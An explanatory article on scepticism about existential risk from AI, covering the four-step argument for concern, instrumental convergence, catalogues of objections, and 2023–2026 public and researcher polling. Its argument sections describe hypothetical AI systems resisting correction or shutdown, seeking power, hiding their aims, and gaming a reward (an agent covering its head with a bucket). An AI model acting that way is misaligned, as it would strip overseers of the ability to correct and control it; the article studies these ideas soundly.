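# Scepticism about existential risk from AI, and efforts to build wider understanding of it

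## The claim in dispute and the ways of doubting it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Some researchers rank it among the most serious problems humanity faces. Others think the danger is tiny, too vague to assess, or a distraction from harm AI already does. In this dispute, a sceptic is someone who doubts that the risk is substantial or that it deserves priority. A sceptic may still distrust AI or the companies that build it.

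Philosophers and a few computer scientists had discussed existential risk from AI for well over a decade before the idea reached a mass audience on 30 May 2023. That day the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, also signed. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed when the statement came out.

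Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories and reported that the statement was kept to one sentence because Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about the specific dangers or the remedies. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble, which presented the sentence as a way to "open up discussion". As a result, the signatories named no mechanism, probability or date. They also combined the claim that AI might cause extinction with the claim that preventing this deserves a place near the top of the world's agenda, though a reader can accept the first and reject the second.

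### The argument for concern

The reasoning behind the statement runs, in outline, as follows.

1. AI may come to exceed human ability in most of the fields that give people power over the world, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
2. The goals of such systems may differ from ours, because nobody knows how to specify human aims exactly, or how to check reliably what a trained system is aiming at.
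3. A capable system with other goals has reason to resist correction, since people who correct it or switch it off would keep it from reaching them.
4. People might then lose control for good.

"Goal" need not imply feelings or consciousness. It is enough that the system steers reliably towards some outcomes and away from others.

Philosophers have divided the argument into both fewer and more premises than this. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Joe Carlsmith uses six, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful systems that pursue goals; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems, which pursue the aims their makers or users intend, will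 be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over people; (5) this problem will grow until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's version includes a date and explains that people would release a dangerous system because it would look useful.

The evidence for the second step comes mostly from small experiments. In one that Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Hardly anybody disputes that training can go wrong in this way, but people disagree about how badly. Thorstad points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but threaten nobody. The argument requires misalignment so severe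 that the system would accept disempowering humanity in pursuit of its goals, and Thorstad finds no existing example that comes close.

The fourth step depends on what counts as existential. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of political control that leaves private life largely free. They count only the first three as existential, though other writers would include a permanent loss of control. The loss also doesn't have to be sudden. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open takeover by an uncontrollable system with gradual damage to economic and political institutions, which builds up until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Someone who finds the takeover scenario absurd may still find the gradual one easy to believe.

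### Instrumental convergence

The third step rests on the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard form and credited Stephen Omohundro with the underlying idea. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate no more of them if someone switches it off. Staying on therefore serves its goal, even though nobody gave it a wish to live, and so does getting more computers. The same two means would also serve a machine whose goal was to make paperclips or do cancer research.

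Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, greater intelligence does not by itself bring kinder goals. But the thesis concerns only what is possible, so it leaves open how likely unkind goals are in the systems that companies build.

Thorstad grants that power would help with a great many goals, but argues that this does not mean an agent will pursue it. The claim that an agent will pursue power as far as permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger still. Money would help with most of what Thorstad wants, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point in terms of logic, arguing that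 what serves one of an agent's goals need not serve the whole set.

This objection has no force against the pi machine, which has one goal and no scruples, so its importance depends largely on whether powerful AI systems will resemble the pi machine or the customer in the bank. Thorstad thinks language models already favour the second picture, and describes asking GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This seems weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question tells us little about what a stronger system would do when acting on its own. Thorstad also lists a misaligned system's incentive to hide its aims among the grounds for concern. Direct tests are hard to interpret too. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes Rajamanoharan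 and Nanda's objection that apparent self-preservation in such tests may come from conflicting instructions. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments do not establish the strong form of the thesis, which could still be true.

### Sorting the doubts

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) is the best-known catalogue of objections. It groups them under six headings: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. A later, longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), sorts the doubts "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Both works openly take a side. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nearly all the objections are wrong. He likens denial of AI risk to denial of climate change and ends by proposing ways to reduce scepticism. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives Yampolskiy's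 own estimate of the chance of catastrophe, or "P(doom)", as 99 percent.

The two surveys are useful for finding objections but much less useful for weighing them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply to people who doubt that anyone can build superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) partly by asking them to prove that it could never arise. That shifts the burden of proof without answering the objection. The headings also group together different kinds of objection. Yampolskiy's thirteen technical objections include "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "We can Always just Turn it Off", and a person could easily hold either one while rejecting the other. A forum post, *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, does better because it groups objectors by the point at which they stop accepting the argument. The grouping below follows the same principle.

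**Capability and pace.** Some people doubt step 1. They may think that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of, that current methods will stall, or that machines of this kind are centuries away. The objection about timing is weaker than it looks, because someone who expects such machines in 2200 rejects Carlsmith's premise about 2070 but not the same argument without a date. Cappelen and colleagues add that the danger may not require superintelligence, since millions of systems with human ability could be dangerous if people put them in charge of much of the economy and of weapons.

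**Motive and control.** Other people, including LeCun, accept the claims about capability but doubt that the systems will have hostile goals, or that people will fail to contain them. In podcast interviews, LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy argues on the same podcast that an existential failure allows no second attempt. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analyses these and other guests' interviews, and traces about two thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk to causal claims and forecasts, and only 11 percent to values. The exact shares are not very reliable, because the study used language models to classify the disagreements and the guests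 of one podcast are an unusual sample. Field also found one cluster of AI researchers who see AI as a controllable tool and another who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

**Importance beside present harms.** A sceptic can dispute how existential risk ranks beside present harms without disputing any of the four steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) formally reconstructs one such case. In this argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, so reducing that frailty would reduce the risk. Since there are good reasons to reduce it anyway, the argument concludes that there is little need to devote much to scenarios of AI takeover. That last inference is doubtful, as the paper acknowledges, because work on human frailty might lower the risk and still leave a great deal of it.

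**Whether the risk can be estimated.** Some critics don't call any step of the argument false, but hold that a chain of abstract reasoning about machines that do not exist cannot support a probability or guide useful work. In a 2015 interview quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared proposing specific safety mechanisms to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". The strength of this objection depends on how closely current systems resemble the ones in the argument, and it was stronger in 2015 than it is now.

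A few positions fit none of these groups. Some philosophers deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Other people give a low probability of disaster because they expect governments to ban the dangerous research in time, though they fully accept the warning about what would happen otherwise. In a British poll that the *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* cites, 61 percent of those who put the risk below 1 percent said this was because something else would destroy civilisation first.

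Sceptics and their critics also disagree about who has to prove what. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objected that doomsday scenarios need a long series of conditions to hold, and that the failure of any one would avert the disaster. Cappelen and colleagues instead ask the sceptic for a "survival story", an account of how humanity avoids destruction. They find four: science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, the systems' goals turn out to be safe, or people detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity perishes only if all four fail. Both framings multiply the same kind of probabilities, but they differ in whether the disaster or the rescue looks speculative. If each protection had an even chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the chance of disaster would be about 6 percent; at 80 percent each, it would be about 41 percent.

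### Disbelief, uncertainty, indifference and dislike

Polls and headlines often confuse four largely unrelated states of mind. Disbelief is a judgement that some step of the argument is false or very unlikely. Uncertainty is the lack of a settled judgement, which a respondent may express as "don't know" or, if the poll requires a number, as one near the middle of the scale. An indifferent person may agree that AI could end humanity but not think about it again until next asked. Dislike of AI or its makers implies no view about extinction.

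The wording of the 2023 statement makes the confusion worse, since people can disagree that extinction from AI should be a global priority because they doubt it will happen, don't care, or think climate change is more urgent. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* reports that when Americans who disagreed with the statement were asked why, only 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and some of those thought AI might pose other risks.

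Carol, an invented respondent, is a 54-year-old translator who has lost half her clients to software whose mistakes she now corrects at a lower rate. She thinks AI does more harm than good, believes nothing its makers say, and would vote for almost any law that restrained them. But she laughs when asked whether AI could wipe out humanity. The software she corrects cannot keep track of who is speaking in a dialogue, and she suspects that talk of extinction is meant to make the product sound impressive. She would count as worried in a survey about concern over AI, but as a sceptic in one about extinction. She might well agree with the 2023 statement if someone read it to her, because it sounds like a reason to rein in the companies.

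The opposite combination exists too. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the warning while, as Roose observed, many of the industry's leaders were racing to build the technology faster than their competitors.

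## What the public believes

The share of Americans who were sceptical about existential risk from AI in 2026 was about 7 percent by one survey question and about 73 percent by another. Sampling error explains very little of that difference. Pollsters set people different tasks, so the same person can count as a sceptic in one survey and as worried in the next without changing their mind.

### Why the answer depends on the question

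Surveys of Americans in 2026 measured awareness of existential risk from AI, belief in it and concern about it. In August the Existential Risk Observatory, a group which argues that wider awareness makes regulation more likely, asked 300 adults to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The question did not mention AI, so it measured unprompted awareness. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, on whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and which issues mattered most to them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, covers how concerned adults were that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

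The fourth survey was conducted for the news outlet Politico. Between 13 and 15 September, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought this almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) puts the share who saw a very small risk or none at 22 percent. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) splits that group into 15 percent who saw a small risk and 7 percent who saw none. Sputnik is a Russian state agency, but its figures add up to Landymore's. The remaining 15 percent gave no answer.

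| Survey | What people had to do | Main result | Who might count as a sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, August | Name three possible causes of extinction | 34% named AI | The 66% who did not |
| The Argument, May to June | Say whether extinction from AI is likely | 27% called it likely | The 73% who did not |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Say how concerned they are about human survival | 73% were concerned | The 25% who were not |
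| Politico, in Anadolu Agency's report, September | Rate the size of the risk | 63% saw at least a moderate risk | The 22% who saw little or none, or only the 7% who saw none |

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century. When asked for three causes of extinction, she writes nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. She would not call extinction from AI likely. But a 5 percent chance of everybody dying is a good reason to be "somewhat concerned", so Quinnipiac would count her among the 73 percent. In Politico's survey she might choose "small" or "moderate", since the survey didn't define either word.

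Each question also has its own weakness. The Observatory asks everyone for three causes of extinction, so people who name AI may still think extinction extremely improbable. A question about whether extinction is "likely" misses people who fear a 20 percent chance of it. Quinnipiac's wording, that systems "could potentially" threaten survival, is easy to agree with. People who say they are "concerned" may mean that they think an outcome is probable or that it would be terrible.

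Even two questions about likelihood can give very different results. In October 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53 percent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That is almost twice The Argument's 27 percent, from about eight months later. A real fall of that size seems unlikely, because there was alarming news about AI during those months. The gap is probably due partly to the samples, since YouGov surveyed all adults and The Argument surveyed registered voters, and partly to the wording, since some people may think humanity could be "destroyed" without going extinct.

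Surveys that ask for a number give different results again. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 percent, but the median was about 15 percent. Someone could quote the first figure to show that Americans dismiss the risk, or the second to show that they take it seriously.

The word "skeptical" in a poll can also mislead. Around the start of April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose any number of words. Of these adults, 38 percent chose "skeptical", 47 percent "concerned" and 54 percent "cautious". None of these words implies a view about extinction.

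Together, the surveys suggest that few people flatly deny the risk. Perhaps a fifth to a quarter of Americans think it negligible or are untroubled by it. A much larger group thinks extinction is possible but does not expect it. Whether these people are sceptics depends on how high a risk must be to count as "substantial".

### Belief without priority

Only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's survey put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who called extinction likely, so only about 2 percent of all voters both called it likely and put AI in their top two. Most of the voters who gave AI high priority therefore did not say that extinction was likely, and must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

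The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because a list of two issues leaves out much that people care about. The results look quite different when pollsters let people rate an issue without ranking it against others. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People can call several things very important without choosing between them, so these ratings are weak evidence of what would decide somebody's vote.

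Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Jain cites the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The survey offers a little support for this view, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

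*Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports two waves of one survey, the first in February and March and the second in June and July. Each wave included about 1,300 adults, and 1,241 people took part in both. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 42 to 39 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. People did not need a theory of machine motives to form a view on a data centre, which may be built near their homes and raise their electricity bills.

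Everyday use of AI may also keep people from thinking about extinction. In the Yahoo survey that SmarterArticles describes, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts a typical manager, who uses AI mainly as a search engine and for writing better emails, with staff at AI companies, who spend all day watching their systems improve. This contrast is a journalist's sketch and is not based on a survey, but it offers a plausible reason why someone might tell a pollster that AI could end humanity and still use it for routine tasks such as drafting letters.

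### The trend in unprompted awareness

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked its open question repeatedly, so its results are among the few that can show change over several years.

| Date | Share naming AI as a possible cause of extinction |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

The Observatory counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". By this count, awareness grew by a little over one percentage point a month in early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and by less than half a point a month from April 2023 to December 2025. Growth then returned to its early 2023 pace. The Observatory tentatively attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about misbehaving AI agents.

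The direction of the change is much more reliable than the 34 percent figure. The Observatory recruits Americans fluent in English through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and these participants may well follow technology more closely than the average adult. The Observatory also says that some participants do not take the questions seriously, that some answers contradict each other, and that the figure means little by itself. If each wave had 300 participants drawn at random, chance could easily produce the 3-point rise between 2023 and 2024 but would rarely produce the 10-point rise in 2026. However, the participants were volunteers, and this calculation does not account for changes in the kind of person who signs up.

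A person can also become "aware" in this sense without becoming more convinced. Someone who has read a dozen articles about extinction from AI and thinks they are all silly may still remember it when filling in a third blank.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Landymore quotes Coxon's claims that Anthropic was "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

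Coxon was not a prominent figure. Axios describes a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, and notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others had been giving similar warnings for years. Even so, Axios put the attention on X alone at 142 million views after about a day and a half. (Views are not people, since one user can account for many of them.)

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science and remained at the company, then replied publicly, agreeing that AI could kill humanity and putting the chance of this within the next decade at over 10 percent. The reply made the story harder to dismiss as a departing employee's grievance. CBS, the BBC and the Guardian covered it, and members of Congress from both parties responded. Within days Amodei published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk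 and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the essay.

### Whether the warnings moved opinion

Public First began its interviews for Politico five days after Coxon's post, and several other polls followed. They show that the public is worried, but they cannot show what the post changed unless someone asked the same questions before it.

The Yahoo survey of October 2025 is a poor baseline for Politico's. Both concern AI destroying humanity, but Yahoo's respondents chose between degrees of likelihood and Politico's between sizes of risk, and there is no good reason to prefer either of two ways to match their answers. The share of believers rose from 53 to 63 percent if "likely" corresponds to "at least a moderate risk", but fell to 37 percent if it corresponds to "significant" or "almost certain".

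Where pollsters repeated a question, the evidence for a sudden change is weak. A Quinnipiac University poll found in late September that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, though views on extinction could have shifted separately. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* repeats a question about the end of humanity and reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026. The change could have happened at any point in those three years.

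In another survey, from March 2026 and so closer to the event, YouGov asked about the chance that "a technology" would end the human race, and found 41 percent concerned and 45 percent not. Wording alone, rather than a shift in opinion, might account for most of the gap between that 41 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent in September. Quinnipiac named AI, and asked about a threat to survival rather than the end of the human race.

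CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* poll, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of early October, most voters thought that the Trump administration and Congress did not take AI's risks seriously enough, as Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports. A day later, Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Our World in Data has remarked that most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots and that comparable long-run data is rare, a limitation that applies to these polls too.

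The warnings drew attention, but these polls cannot show whether they changed many people's beliefs. Even with better polls, it would be hard to separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of Amodei's essay, which came out the same week. The most useful evidence would be another wave of the Observatory's open question, because its August wave took place shortly before the warnings.

### Who doubts

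American liberals have become more worried than conservatives that AI might end humanity. In 2023, YouGov found 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives concerned about this. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Conservatives' concern hardly changed even though President Trump has dismissed the warnings, which suggests that the gap didn't open only because people followed their party's leaders.

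The party gap in Politico's survey was smaller. Seventy percent of those who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of those who had voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to think destruction almost certain. They differed more over whether to pause development, which 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters wanted. A Trump voter who opposes a pause may therefore accept that AI is dangerous but also be weighing its benefits or competition with China.

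The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the most complete figures by age and use of AI. It asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years, so the table below shows general pessimism about AI, not belief that AI will cause human extinction.

| Group | Expected a negative effect, February to March | Expected a negative effect, June to July |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 42% | 39% |
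| Democrats | 45% | 41% |
| Independents | 42% | 46% |
| Republicans | 38% | 36% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 53% | 47% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 47% | 42% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 36% | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 32% | 30% |
| Had not used AI in the past month | 46% | 54% |
| Light users | 47% | 40% |
| Heavy users | 34% | 29% |

Some of these groups had fewer than 200 members, so changes of a few points between the waves may be due to chance. The contrast between the youngest and oldest adults is large enough to take seriously and appears in both waves. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) connects young people's growing concern with the loss of jobs, so the contrast does not show that they are the most afraid of extinction.

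Surveys conflict on whether people who use AI more worry about it less. Heavy users were less pessimistic than light users and non-users in both of Annenberg's waves. A much larger survey by Anthropic (2026), for which YouGov questioned 51,993 people in November and December 2025, found a similar pattern. About 6 percent of Americans used AI daily both at work and at home, and they worried less than the public about all 20 harms on Anthropic's list. Yet in 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37 percent of people who never used it. Perhaps the few who used AI often in 2023 had read more about its dangers, while by 2025 habitual use had spread to people who just liked it. The questions also differed. We can't tell from these surveys whether using AI reduces worry or people who worry less are more likely to use it, and Anthropic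 suggests that its result reflects the outlook of early adopters.

The evidence on sex and education is thin, partly because Annenberg's tables do not cover either. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, found that being a woman was associated with slightly more concern about AI in general. Together, all the personal characteristics it examined, including politics, explained only 8 percent of the variation in concern. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 60 percent of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI. Anthropic found that postgraduates were nearly 10 percentage points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less. None of these findings concerns extinction. In a British study that did cover it, Rethink Priorities found no clear link between education and naming AI as a possible cause of extinction. Men seemed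 slightly more likely than women to name it, but the true difference could easily be zero.

Pollsters seldom ask doubters for their reasons. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* offers a clue in its finding that 43 percent of Americans, the largest group, thought AI could not reason better than humans. Someone who believes this, and expects it to stay true, rejects the first premise of the argument for existential risk.

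### Britain, the rest of Europe and China

The British study has a better sample than the Existential Risk Observatory's. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain nearly the same open question and weighted the answers by age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote. A language model sorted the answers into categories and people checked the results. About 9 percent of the public would have named AI, which put it far behind climate change (58 percent), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 percent) and pandemics (37 percent), and behind asteroids and other cosmic events (25 percent).

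In 2023, YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes of extinction and let them pick up to three. About 17 percent chose AI, more than named it in the open question. Climate change scored lower on the list, at 38 percent against 58 percent, probably because most people wrote down three causes when asked openly but ticked only about two on the list. Rethink Priorities guesses that people either find extinction from AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or already have it in mind but fear looking silly. If embarrassment is the reason, some of the rise in the American series may reflect people who held the belief all along and have become willing to admit it.

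Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, seemed the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto did not mention it. Rethink Priorities warns against giving this much weight, because Reform voters were less likely to mention climate change and so more likely to give an unusual answer.

More recent British polls cover AI in general. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, after the week's warnings. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that these worries centred on privacy and trust. Half the public used AI every week.

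Elsewhere in Europe, an early Dutch survey by the Existential Risk Observatory found that about 11 percent of respondents named AI without prompting, compared with 7 percent in the Observatory's first American survey. None of these surveys covered China, and the Dutch and British figures for unprompted awareness date from 2024 or earlier, so the surveys cannot show whether the American rise of 2026 happened anywhere else.

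### What people fear, and whom they trust

Many people who worry about AI and human survival may not have a machine takeover in mind. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which prospect concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 12 percent had no opinion. Even if all of the 33 percent were among the 73 percent who feared for human survival, they would make up less than half of that group. The question forced a choice, so some of the 52 percent may fear autonomous agents nearly as much. Anthropic's survey let people flag as many harms as they liked, and they still flagged criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". The most common concern was job loss, which 64 percent flagged.

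Campaigners who cite the 73 percent as support for the argument about power-seeking machines are probably counting many people who were thinking of terrorists or hostile governments. But sceptics who doubt that machines will develop dangerous goals cannot claim those people as allies either, since they may believe that human misuse of AI is enough to threaten survival.

Trust in AI companies is low. In Quinnipiac's survey, 45 percent of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent said "not so much", and only 3 percent said they had a lot. British opinion looks similar. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants.

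In Politico's survey, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe what they say, as Anadolu Agency reports. Another 26 percent thought the leaders are trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. Since few people trust these executives, many Americans must think they are sincere about the danger but unfit to manage it.

Anthropic asked more specifically whom people trusted to decide how AI is developed and used. People trusted independent experts most, at 43 percent. The federal government and international bodies each had 20 percent, state and local government had 19 percent, and AI companies came last with 15 percent. Anthropic is itself an AI company, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the public's distrust of such companies.

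## What AI researchers believe

Many Americans would leave decisions about AI to independent experts, and people on both sides of the dispute over extinction can cite a large survey of such experts. In one survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad. In another, only 3.4 percent of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. These results are compatible, since a researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of such an outcome and still worry more about something else. Both surveys were conducted more than two years ago.

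### The probability that researchers give

The 5 percent figure comes from the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). It had working email addresses for 18,459 people and offered each of them $50 to take part. Of these, 2,778 (15 percent) answered at least one question between 11 and 24 October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed results two years later in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

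All respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each respondent was given one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or period they specified.

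| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
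| "Future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median answer was 10 percent among people asked about losing control of AI, but 5 percent among those asked about AI causing such a disaster in any way. This looks illogical, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster, so it can't be more probable than the disaster itself. But people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once half of a group gives 10 or more. Forty-seven percent did so on the wider question and 51 percent on the narrower one, a difference that chance could explain.

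The means are well above the medians because a minority gave large numbers. The paper's first version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports that one respondent in ten gave at least a 25 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. So although a typical answer was 5 percent, respondents did not agree on that figure. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

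Earlier surveys with different samples and wordings found similar concern, though their figures differ. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2 percent. They also cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, of whom 36 percent found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

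A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI does not necessarily accept the argument about power-seeking machines. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, such as surprising people or finding unexpected ways to reach goals. Taking action to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not.

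The survey also summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument, which relies on instrumental convergence. AI Impacts found that 54 percent of respondents thought this argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Only 31 percent thought that working on the problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 30 percent thought it less valuable. Many researchers therefore accept that the problem is real but doubt that it deserves priority today. The survey also found that 55 percent thought concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

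### The worry that researchers name first

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey with a broader sample than that of Grace and colleagues, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team, at University College London, identified people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

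The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and did not ask for any probabilities. The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
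| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

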